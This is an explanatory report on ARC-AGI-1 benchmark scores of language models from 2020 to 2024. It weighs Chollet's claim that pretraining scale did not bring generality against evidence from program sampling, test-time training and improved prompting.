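# Pretraining scale and ARC-AGI-1 scores of pure language models, 2020–2024

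## The benchmark and the scores behind the 0-to-5% trend

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of puzzles on small coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet released it in 2019, as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver infers from a few examples and applies to a new grid. People can solve nearly all of the puzzles, but AI systems did badly on them for about five years.

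Over the same years, large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, grew enormously. Developers build these models mainly by pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Pretraining scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) used in this stage, before any fine-tuning. Increasing it brought large gains on tests of language, coding and mathematics, but only small gains on ARC-AGI-1. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (20 December 2024), Chollet reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

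Chollet took this as evidence that scaling up pretraining does not give models the ability to deal with novelty. Others replied that the models partly had this ability but that a single direct answer failed to show it. Both sides rely on a few scores from different puzzle sets, prompts and testers.

### The puzzles

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a competition built around the benchmark, describes the format. A puzzle has two or more demonstration pairs, with a median of three, and one or more test inputs. Every grid is a rectangle of at most 30 rows by 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver gets two attempts per test input. Chollet's original rules allowed three, and some older results are based on three attempts.

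ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a very easy puzzle in which every grid is two cells by two. In the first example, the input has colour 1 in the top-left cell and black in the other three, and the output has colour 1 in all four. The second example has a single cell of colour 4 at the bottom left, and its output is all 4s. The third does the same with colour 6. The test input has one cell of colour 8 at the bottom right, and the answer is four 8s because the rule is to fill the grid with the one colour present. No example uses colour 8 or has its coloured cell at the bottom right, so copying an earlier output fails.

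An answer gets credit only if the grid's size and every cell are correct. This is much harder on the real test than on a four-cell grid, because output grids in the public evaluation set average 235 cells. A solver that got each cell right 99% of the time, independently, would get a grid of that size entirely right less than 10% of the time.

The puzzles need no language and no facts about the world. They assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which young children already have: that objects persist and touch, that things can be counted, some basic geometry. The benchmark has 400 easy training puzzles and three harder sets for evaluation:

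- The public evaluation set has 400 puzzles, with answers, that anyone can download.
- The semi-private set has 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize has never published but does send to commercial models through their interfaces. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, the organisers picked these by hand and introduced the set in mid-2024.
- The private set has 100 puzzles that stay fully hidden. Competition entries run on it offline, which rules out models like GPT-4o.

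### How people do

The human scores people usually quote for ARC-AGI-1, 97% and 98%, come from two testers who tried the original private set. Between them, they solved every task.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger study, run at New York University. For the public evaluation set, the researchers recruited 946 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker received a few randomly chosen puzzles and had three attempts at each, learning after every attempt whether it was right. The average success rate was 47.8% on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. About a quarter of the participants left some of their puzzles unfinished. The three-attempt average is 55.9% if the missing answers are counted as failures and 68.9% if they are counted as successes.

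For 98.8% of the public evaluation puzzles, at least one worker found the solution. Roughly ten people tried each puzzle, so this shows that the puzzles are solvable but gives little indication of how well a typical person does on them. A fairer human baseline for a single model with two attempts is about 60%.

### Which scores count as a pure language model's

Here, a "pure LLM" is a language model that answers a direct prompt with its weights frozen, without searching over candidate answers and without having been trained to reason at length first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses "base LLM" to mean roughly the same thing, single-shot inference without extended reasoning. The label depends on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself, so GPT-4o counts as pure when it answers once, but not when a program draws thousands of candidates from it and picks among them.

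The GPT-3 figure comes from Chollet and his co-authors' technical report, which states that the original model scored 0% on the public evaluation set by direct prompting but doesn't give the prompt. The three 2024 baselines, for GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are better documented. ARC Prize first published them in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, describing the prompting as minimal. The prompt labelled the example pairs and the test input, wrote each grid as lists of numbers, and asked for the output grid in the same form. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) confirms that all three models were tested with the same setup.

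GPT-4, released between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, fits the trend less neatly. Chollet's December post puts its score "near 0" without naming a test. In independent tests reported in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) gave GPT-4 a short explanation of the game and then the grids as digits, one digit per token (the unit of text a model processes). It solved 15 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (3.75%) with its first answer, and 32 (8%) with three guesses and the help of rotated and transposed copies of the grids. The second method goes slightly beyond a pure LLM. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 and the ARC Challenge*, reports 7% on a 100-item public test set with a prompt that gave no explanation.

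| Model | Semi-private set | Public puzzles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | not tested | 0% | Chollet and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | "near 0", set not named | "near 0", set not named | ARC Prize |
| GPT-4, first answer | not tested | 3.75% (15 of 400) | Bober-Irizar and Banerjee |
| GPT-4, three guesses | not tested | 8% (32 of 400) | Bober-Irizar and Banerjee |
| GPT-4, no explanation | not tested | 7% (100-item set) | *GPT-4 and the ARC Challenge* |
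| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% | Chollet and colleagues |

"Near 0" is a little harsh on GPT-4, though 3.75% is not far off it.

Some studies report higher scores for GPT-4, but these need careful interpretation. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, found that it solved 77 of 800 puzzles, or 9.6%, but half of them were the easy training puzzles. Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, report 11.9% on their own text version of ARC. On ConceptARC, a related benchmark designed to be easier, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 33% for GPT-4 with detailed instructions and a solved example, compared with 19% in an earlier test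 with a bare prompt. The wording of the prompt can therefore change these scores considerably.

### How solid the zero and the five are

At least one early near-zero result came from a problem with the test. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists ARC among the tasks on which no model did better than chance in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Mirchandani's group traced the near-zero results to formatting. BIG-Bench wrote the digits of a grid side by side, and many models' tokenisers merged neighbouring digits, so that an 8 and a 6 became the single unit "86" and the pattern disappeared. With the digits kept apart, Google's PaLM solved 42 of the 800 puzzles.

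Tokenization probably explains little of GPT-3's score of zero. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee kept one digit per token, and the two smaller GPT-3 models they tried solved 0 and 2 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. An early instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-001, solved 11 of 800 in Mirchandani's test. The original GPT-3's true score is likely within one or two percentage points of zero.

The 0-to-5% trend compares GPT-3's score on the public set with GPT-4o's score on the semi-private set. On the public set alone, the rise is from 0% to 9%. All three 2024 models scored higher on the public set than on the semi-private one. ARC Prize's list of possible reasons includes small samples, uneven difficulty and contamination, meaning that the puzzles or their solutions were in a model's training data. The public answers are on GitHub, which many developers use for training data. Contamination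 of language models cannot fully explain the gap, though, because a hand-built search program from 2020 fell even further between the two sets. Neither set is clearly the right one to use. The semi-private score is the safer measure of ability on unseen puzzles, but nobody has one for GPT-3. If the public set is easier, GPT-3 would also have scored zero or close to it on the semi-private set. The 0-to-5% rise is therefore a fair guess at the semi-private trend, and 0 to 9% is the measured public one. Both of GPT-4o's scores are far below the workers' 47.8% on a first attempt.

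Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the bigger omission. With the same prompt, it scored nearly three times as high as GPT-4o on the semi-private set. Chollet's sentence is explicitly about OpenAI's models, and tracking one developer's models is reasonable. But people use the sentence as a claim about pretraining in general, and the natural endpoint for that claim is the best pure LLM of 2024. The trend then ends at 14% on the semi-private set, or 21% on public puzzles.

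How much of that gap could be luck? With 100 puzzles, quite a lot. Suppose the puzzles are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* puzzles, the Wilson formula, which behaves well near zero, gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For GPT-4o, *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 100, so the interval is (0.0692 ± 0.0468)/1.0384, or roughly 2% to 11%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with *p* = 0.14, it is (0.1592 ± 0.0707)/1.0384, roughly 8.5% to 22%. The two overlap. (ARC Prize chose the puzzles by hand, so the random-draw assumption is itself only approximate.)

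LeGris and colleagues note that Claude's score on the public set rests on only 150 of the 400 puzzles, with 19.3% right on the first attempt and 20.7% within two. The same formula gives an interval of about 15% to 28% for Claude, and about 7% to 12% for GPT-4o if it ran on all 400. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the two models is very likely real. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 could easily be noise on either set.

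### What changed between the models

Judging the effect of scale from these scores requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of training) for GPT-3. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes it as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. That would make GPT-4's pretraining compute roughly 50 times GPT-3's.

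GPT-4o's training compute is also undisclosed. Epoch AI estimates it at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly 30 to 160 times GPT-3's and could be less or more than GPT-4's. GPT-4o may even have fewer parameters than GPT-4. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) puts GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion, and argues that the leading models of late 2024 were around ten times smaller than GPT-4. So the large increase in scale came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and if GPT-4o did score higher than GPT-4, scale need not have been the reason.

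The GPT models differed in more than size. Gendron and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they describe as two 175-billion-parameter models built on the same base and tuned differently. The first scored 10.5% and the second 3.3%. In Mirchandani's test, text-davinci-003 solved 85 of 800 puzzles, more than GPT-4 did. A later review, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), reports that result as 10.6% overall and 6.75% on the public test set. If that is right, a model with GPT-3's parameter count had already come most of the way from 0% to GPT-4o's 9%, though with a different prompt. Tuning and training data can evidently matter as much as a large jump in size, and the GPT series varied all three at once, so it is not a controlled scaling experiment.

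The nearest thing to a controlled test of model size is a comparison by Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, who gave identical prompts to four LLaMA models that Meta had trained in similar ways at different sizes. Counting only first answers, the models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters solved 0, 1, 3 and 5 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. With the easier training puzzles included, they solved 7, 8, 14 and 23 out of 800. A roughly tenfold increase in parameters thus about tripled the number of solved puzzles, but the largest model still failed on 97% of the 800. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) also found that larger models consistently outperformed smaller ones on a sample of 100 ARC puzzles.

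## The case that pretraining scale alone did not help

Chollet's argument starts from a view of what intelligence is, and the scores come in only at the end. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. Being good at a particular task is something else.
2. ARC-AGI-1 measures intelligence in this sense because nobody can prepare for its puzzles in advance.
3. A language model with frozen weights retrieves and applies procedures that it stored during training. It cannot combine them into a new procedure for a new puzzle.
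4. Developers scaled these models up enormously between 2020 and 2024, and the ARC-AGI-1 scores barely moved.

He concludes that scale improved models' skill but not their generality. In their report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues write that "generality in frontier AI systems had been roughly static" over the period.

Chollet also makes a weaker claim, for which the evidence is considerably better. In ARC Prize's December 2024 post on o3, a new OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, he writes that simply scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 "is not enough". This claim is weaker because someone could agree that bigger models would never solve the benchmark by answering directly and still think they had become somewhat more general.

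### Skill and the ability to learn

The definition comes from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. As Chollet and colleagues restate it, a generally intelligent system can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for. Chollet defines it this way because developers can produce skill at a task with enough training data. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat every human, but we can infer little from its strength about how fast it would learn a different game. Chollet therefore judges performance relative to a system's prior knowledge and how much practice it had.

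On this view, a language model's gains in coding or on exams are weak evidence of learning, because its training text contains huge numbers of similar problems. Experiments can't refute the underlying definition, which seems a reasonable way to separate learning from recall. But an ARC-AGI-1 score is the percentage of puzzles solved, not a direct measure of efficiency. The benchmark gives a solver only a few examples per puzzle but doesn't limit what it saw beforehand or how much computation it uses.

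Chollet and colleagues accept that any method that searches for answers can score higher with a larger compute budget, so they say that a score reflects both the approach and the budget. By their estimate, a system that used a language model to write and debug about 100 million programs per puzzle could reach 85%, but it would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles, and few people would call it efficient learning.

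### What brute force could already do

If the puzzles really are new to every solver, a large memory should help little. But programs that had learned nothing solved many of them, which is a problem for Chollet.

These programs work by brute-force search. A programmer first writes a set of basic grid operations, known as a domain-specific language, such as rotating the grid, cropping it to one object or recolouring a shape. The search tries each operation, then each sequence of two, then each sequence of three, and so on. It keeps any sequence that turns every example input into the right output, and runs that sequence on the test input. With 100 operations there are 10,000 sequences of length two and 100 million of length four, so the method runs out of time on puzzles with complicated rules.

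Even so, it did well. Chollet and colleagues report that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private evaluation set this way, while no deep-learning entry got above 1%. They also found that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any team solved it. This count is generous, since a real entry would have to pick two answers from everything those teams submitted. The best single entry of this kind later reached 40%.

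In ARC Prize's December post, Chollet uses these results to argue that scaling had brought language models nowhere near what "basic brute enumeration" achieved years earlier, which he puts at up to 50%. He is clearly right if the comparison is with the 40% and 49% figures, but the gap to the 2020 winner is smaller than he suggests. The interval around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14% reaches 22%, and the winner's score comes from a different puzzle set.

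The same results are evidence that people can prepare for the puzzles. The programmers could not foresee any particular hidden puzzle, but by studying hundreds of public ones they could foresee many of the parts. Those parts and a mechanical search were enough to solve up to half of the hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a large fraction of the dataset is "overly susceptible" to brute force and carries no useful signal about progress towards general intelligence. They give this as one reason for building a successor, ARC-AGI-2.

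This concession makes the language models' low scores harder to interpret. A puzzle that blind search can solve is a poor test of generality, so failing it is weak evidence that a model lacks generality. The model may lack something simpler, such as the chance to try a rule on the examples and discard it if it doesn't fit. Brute-force programs do this thousands of times per puzzle, while a model that answers directly gets one pass. The comparison therefore tests the effect of search as well as the difference between small programs and large networks. Chollet would probably agree, since he thinks the models lacked some kind of search at test time. But that leaves open how much useful knowledge they had already gained from pretraining.

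Language models did not obviously improve program search, either. According to Chollet and colleagues, program search guided by deep learning and brute-force search both scored in the 40% range in 2024 with comparable compute. This is decent evidence for Chollet's view, although the brute-force entries benefited from operations that people had designed for ARC over several years.

The results of a later system with no pretraining strengthen this case. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a neural network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu with only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, looking for the puzzle's most compact description. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, more than twice GPT-4o's share of the public puzzles. GPT-3, with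 over two million times as many parameters, had solved none. A system can therefore reach 20% without pretraining, though pretraining may still help systems that have it.

### "Memorize, fetch, apply"

In ARC Prize's December post, Chollet explains why a model with so much knowledge would do so badly. He describes a language model as a store of "vector programs", small procedures encoded as numbers in its weights. A prompt leads the model to fetch the matching program and run it on the input. Pretraining on more text adds more programs, so a bigger model becomes competent at more things. He calls this "memorize, fetch, apply", and says that such a system can reach any level of skill given the right training data but "cannot adapt to novelty or pick up new skills on the fly".

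Chollet thinks that adapting takes both a stock of reusable programs and the ability to recombine them into a new one. He thinks language models have more than enough stored programs. A puzzle might require the solver to find the largest shape, mirror it and paint it the colour of the smallest shape. A model might have a program for each step and still fail, because none of its programs does all three and it cannot build one that does with frozen weights and a single direct answer.

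This account is plausible but has little support. Chollet presents it as his own mental model, and the evidence he offers in the post is the low ARC-AGI-1 scores, the same scores he uses the account to explain. Independent evidence, such as a study of what happens inside a model as it works on a puzzle, would make the argument much less circular.

Taken literally, the account also predicts too little success. If every puzzle is new, and a frozen model cannot deal with anything new, it should solve none. Yet GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solved some. Either some puzzles are familiar enough for a stored program to work, or frozen models can do a little recombination. The brute-force results make the first explanation easy to believe, but they don't rule out the second.

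Chollet and colleagues claim more specifically that no "static inference-style transduction solution" scores above 11%. Transduction means predicting the output grid directly, without first writing a program for the rule, and "static" means that the model's weights do not change during the test. They contrast these solutions with systems that briefly retrain on each puzzle's examples, and conclude that classical deep learning cannot generalize to new tasks.

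In their results table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 14% on the semi-private set and 21% on the public one, with a prompt that only asked for the output grid. That is static transduction by their definition, yet both scores are above 11%. They do not explain the discrepancy. Most likely, the 11% refers to the private set, which is never used to test commercial models. Small samples could explain the 14%, whose interval includes 11%, but not the 21%, whose interval starts at about 15%.

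If the 11% refers to the private set, the claim may well be true, but it has little to do with scale. Entries in the 2024 competition had to run on a single graphics processor and finish 100 puzzles within 12 hours, so the 11% limit would apply to models small enough to meet those rules.

### How little the scores moved

The competition's history has the same weakness as evidence about scale, because the rules kept out the largest language models. The top score could have stayed low however much those models improved. It rose from 20% in 2020 to 33% by early 2024, and Chollet and colleagues attribute most of the progress before 2024 to better domain-specific languages. They take the slow rise as a sign that progress towards general intelligence had stalled.

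The direct-prompting scores are better evidence, and they did rise. In Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's LLaMA comparison, a tenfold increase in size about tripled the number of solved puzzles. If each further tenfold increase did the same, a model with 6.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as the biggest LLaMA, would solve roughly a quarter of the puzzles. This extrapolation is very uncertain because it relies on only four models and small counts of solved puzzles. If the training data grew in proportion to the model's size, training it would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

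A trend like that fits the claim that scaling was not enough, but not the stronger claim in Chollet and colleagues' report that scaling "did not improve the ability to tackle tasks" for which a model had no training data, unless the extra puzzles the larger models solved resembled something in their training data. That could be true, but the scores alone can't show it.

### Direct answers after 2024

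If pretraining scale does little for ARC-AGI-1, newer models that answer directly should do badly too, and some did. In a 2025 comparison on the semi-private set, ARC Prize reported 5.5% for xAI's Grok 3, 4.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano. GPT-4.1-Nano is a small model, so its score is no surprise. The other two models did about as well as GPT-4o and much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both scored 0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

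The most telling comparison is between two models from the same developer, Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 Mini, which reasons before it answers. On its low setting, Grok 3 Mini scored 16.5%, three times as much as Grok 3, and both cost about one cent per puzzle to run. This is as expected from Chollet's argument, although the models may also differ in their training data.

However, three low scores from the bottom of ARC Prize's table do not show that pure language models' scores stayed flat overall. A March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize*, also includes GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking switched off. The best score among those models, not Grok 3's, should be compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14%. For late 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* gives 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for several models, including GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable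 5.2. These scores cannot be treated as pure language model results, because the source gives one figure per model and does not separate runs without reasoning.

Even with its reasoning switched off, a recent model differs from a 2024 model. Its developer has usually trained it to work through problems at length, and that training changes the same weights that produce its direct answers. A high score could reflect this later training as easily as better pretraining.

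A result from September 2026 shows how blurred the category has become. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a newer benchmark in which a model explores small interactive games and works out their rules. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard set-up, about twice the 17.5% it got on "low". But it took many turns and carried written notes from one to the next, which gave it much more room to work things out than a single direct answer to a grid puzzle would. The "none" run was also the most expensive of the six in that set-up, at nearly $50,000.

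Newer models may also have been trained on a lot of ARC material. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3, their prompt presented the grids as plain integers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC's displays use for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues infer that ARC data are well represented in the model, but they cannot tell whether the data were included deliberately or how much they raised the score.

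Both problems would tend to push scores up. A low score from a recent model, such as Grok 3's 5.5%, is therefore fairly good evidence for Chollet's view, since the model failed despite possible advantages that GPT-3 lacked. An equally surprising high score would be weaker evidence against his view, because reasoning training or familiarity with the puzzles might explain it.

### Chollet's later view of scale

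By January 2026 Chollet gave pretraining a larger role but still did not consider it sufficient. In *ARC Prize 2025*, he and his colleagues write that AI can now reliably automate a type of task if the pretraining data cover the subject well enough and there is a way to check the answers. They credit reasoning systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle problems slightly outside what they know. They also compare the invention of such reasoning to that of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

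This is compatible with what he wrote in 2024, when he already listed knowledge as one of the two things that adapting to novelty requires, but the emphasis is different. In the December 2024 post, he wrote that o3's improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything", while admitting that he could only speculate about how o3 worked. According to the 2026 report, how well a system reasons depends on how much its underlying model knows, and most of that knowledge comes from pretraining. Chollet and his co-authors regard this dependence as a defect. They argue that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way, and that separating the two will take new ideas.

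They also wrote that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" that leads to paradigm-shifting innovation remained science fiction. Within eight months, GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's own tools for preserving its reasoning between turns, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more actions than people to learn these games. It called the result a material milestone but did not claim that the model was generally intelligent, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. The result undercuts the expectation that AI would keep learning less efficiently than people. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about pretraining, because GPT-6 Astra used far more than pretraining and a single direct answer.

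## The case that one-shot answers hid the models' ability

A language model that must give a single direct answer cannot search for a solution, so a low score may reflect the way it was tested as much as its ability. Several researchers gave models more computation on each puzzle, got much higher scores, and concluded that direct answers had understated the models' ability.

Chollet had said that language models "would do really well on ARC puzzles" if they were capable of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) replied that GPT-4o's in-context learning was very weak but was "some learning nevertheless". He expected scale to solve the benchmark once models had suitable tools and prompts.

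In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) write that models "often possess the latent capacities needed to tackle ARC-AGI", and that the hard part is getting models to express them reliably. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman defend deep learning more than they defend models with frozen weights. They treat the network and its training algorithm as two parts of one solver, which keeps learning during the test.

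Greenblatt used GPT-4o as OpenAI released it, while the other two teams retrained their models on ARC-like puzzles. His result is therefore better evidence of what ordinary pretraining had produced.

### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Greenblatt's method is a form of program synthesis: GPT-4o writes code for the rule, and running the code produces the answer.

1. The prompt shows each grid as an image and as text. The text gives every cell a coordinate, lists the connected shapes and, if the grids are the same size, marks the cells that change between input and output.
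2. Handwritten examples demonstrate how to reason about a puzzle and then write the rule in Python. GPT-4o does this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
3. A computer runs every program on the example inputs. If few programs get all the examples right, GPT-4o sees what the 12 most promising failures produced and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that fit all the examples vote on the test output.

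Greenblatt's method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles with three guesses and 48% with two. Greenblatt had planned to use fewer programs for a later submission, which Chollet and colleagues list at 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o had scored 9% and 5% on those sets when asked once. Memorised public answers probably don't explain the gain, since the submission did about as well on unpublished puzzles.

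Much of the improvement came from better prompts and from the repair step. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, Greenblatt's first prompt solved 25% of the puzzles and his best prompt solved 30%. All of the roughly 5,000 programs together solved 37%, and repair raised this to 50%. He estimates that without repair, the best prompt would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%.

Greenblatt also found that, before repair, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Repair fixes about a fifth of the remaining failures, including some that extra sampling would have fixed anyway, so after repair a doubling adds only about 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. At that rate, going from 50% to 85%, the competition's target, would take 35/2.4 ≈ 14.6 doublings from 8,000 programs per puzzle, or roughly 200 million.

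Chollet and colleagues' estimate of about 100 million lies between these figures. All of these estimates assume a straight-line trend that Greenblatt himself expects to break down in fewer than ten further doublings, so only their order of magnitude is useful.

From the 50% result, Greenblatt argues that at least one of three claims must be false:

- Scoring about 50% requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
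- Selecting from a few thousand programs does not itself count as learning.
- Language models never learn while they are running.

Greenblatt rejects the last. A critic could reject the first, since brute-force search had reached 40% on the private set without learning anything. Greenblatt answers that 6,000 random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must already have been close to the rule. This argument is fairly persuasive, and the repair step strengthens it, because the model improved its programs using information about errors it had just made. Still, a large stock of familiar grid operations, plus a little guidance from the examples, might be enough to find the right program. The result is evidence of some learning in context, but it doesn't show how much.

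### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes the model's weights for each puzzle. Cole and Osman's team, MindsAI, began using it on ARC in 2023. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the method in detail.

Suppose a puzzle has three examples. The method hides one and asks the model to predict its output from the other two. Since the correct output is known, the model can train on it. Hiding each example in turn gives three practice puzzles, and rotating, flipping, recolouring and reordering them gives up to 250. The model trains briefly on these by adjusting a small set of extra weights, which the method discards before the next puzzle. The adapted model then answers several rotated or flipped versions of the real test, and a vote picks two answers to submit.

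This method raised the public evaluation score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which the researchers had already trained on synthetic ARC-like puzzles, from 18.3% to 47.1%. Combined with another group's models, it scored about 62% on the public set but only 47.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than ten points between those sets as a sign of overfitting, so the semi-private score is the safer estimate.

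Akyürek and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using a 1-billion-parameter model and 80 puzzles. Without the rotations, flips and recolourings, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles, a drop of 55%. It solved 11 fewer (38%) when trained on separate input-output pairs instead of small practice puzzles, and 7 fewer (24%) when all puzzles shared one set of extra weights. By these figures, the full method solved 29 of the 80. The paper reports an overall rise from 5% to 29%, apparently because it labels counts of puzzles as percentages. Whether those figures are counts or percentages, the number of solved puzzles rose about sixfold.

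Because training on separate pairs lowers performance, test-time training seems to work partly by making the model better at using examples in its prompt, which builds on in-context learning instead of replacing it.

Model size mattered less after test-time training than before it. Larger Llama models scored higher beforehand, but the 1-billion and 3-billion versions scored about the same afterward. Cole and Osman tested different sizes of LongT5, an older text model, on the private set. Their small model scored 0% without test-time methods and 12% with them, and their large one went from 10% to 26%. A medium-sized model with about ten times as much ARC training scored only 5% without test-time methods but 39% with them. Cole and Osman call this prior ARC training "indispensable" for the best results. Some of the ability that test-time training brings out therefore came from training on ARC-like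 puzzles after the original pretraining.

### Asking the same model in different ways

Franzen and his co-authors, who competed as the ARChitects, won the 2024 competition with 53.5% on the private set. (MindsAI scored 55.5% but did not publish its code, which made it ineligible.) They first trained their models on RE-ARC, a program that generates new examples of the 400 public training puzzles without adding new rules. Franzen and colleagues then measured how much each later step added on the public evaluation set:

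| Method so far | Llama, 3 billion parameters | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two direct answers | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Plus test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| Plus answers to 16 versions of the puzzle | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Plus scoring across versions | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Plus depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

The scoring step uses the model to judge its own answers. For a puzzle *p* and a candidate answer *s*, the program applies each transformation φⱼ, such as a rotation, to both, and multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns:

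score(*s*) = ∏ⱼ P(φⱼ(*s*) | φⱼ(*p*))

If a wrong answer has probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01 in three versions, its score is their product, 0.003. A right answer with 0.3 in each scores 0.027 and ranks higher, even though the wrong one was more probable in two versions. The depth-first search builds candidate grids one token at a time and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold, which is 9% in the final system.

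For the larger model, the steps after test-time training raised the score from 44.5% to 71.6% without changing the weights again. This is good evidence for the hidden-ability view, because the adapted model could already produce and select many right answers that two direct attempts missed. The whole procedure cost only about two cents per puzzle.

Whether a model solves a puzzle also depends on the form of its answer. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained two copies of the same Llama model on the same synthetic puzzles, one to write Python programs (induction) and the other to predict the output grid directly (transduction). Each copy failed most of the puzzles that the other solved, and this held when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Programs did better at counting and at combining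 several operations, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

With larger training sets and more test-time computation, induction (writing a program) solved 38% of the public evaluation puzzles, transduction (predicting the grid directly) solved 43%, and the two together solved 56.75%. A test that accepts only a predicted grid will therefore leave out puzzles that a similar model could solve in code. But induction needs many attempts. A version that used less compute, with fewer than 400 programs per puzzle, solved 14% of the public puzzles and 4% of the private ones.

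### Reading the grids

Some failures may happen before the model starts reasoning. Greenblatt found that GPT-4o could not extract the cell colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12 and was already bad at 8 by 8. He estimates that his first prompt would have needed 43,000 programs to match what his improved prompts achieved with about 4,000. The improved prompts described the grids in more useful ways, but he also changed the worked examples, so the gain can't all be attributed to the descriptions.

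Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate the two kinds of failure. In their two-stage method, a model first describes each image without seeing the others, so its descriptions cannot reveal a rule that links the images. A model then gets the descriptions and the images and tries to solve the puzzle. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller and simpler ARC-style puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8.05% to 20.13%.

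The effect was larger on ACRE, a test of causal reasoning about pictured objects. A weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 22% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions, and 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions. GPT-4o alone scored 93%. Most of the difference between the two models here was evidently in perception.

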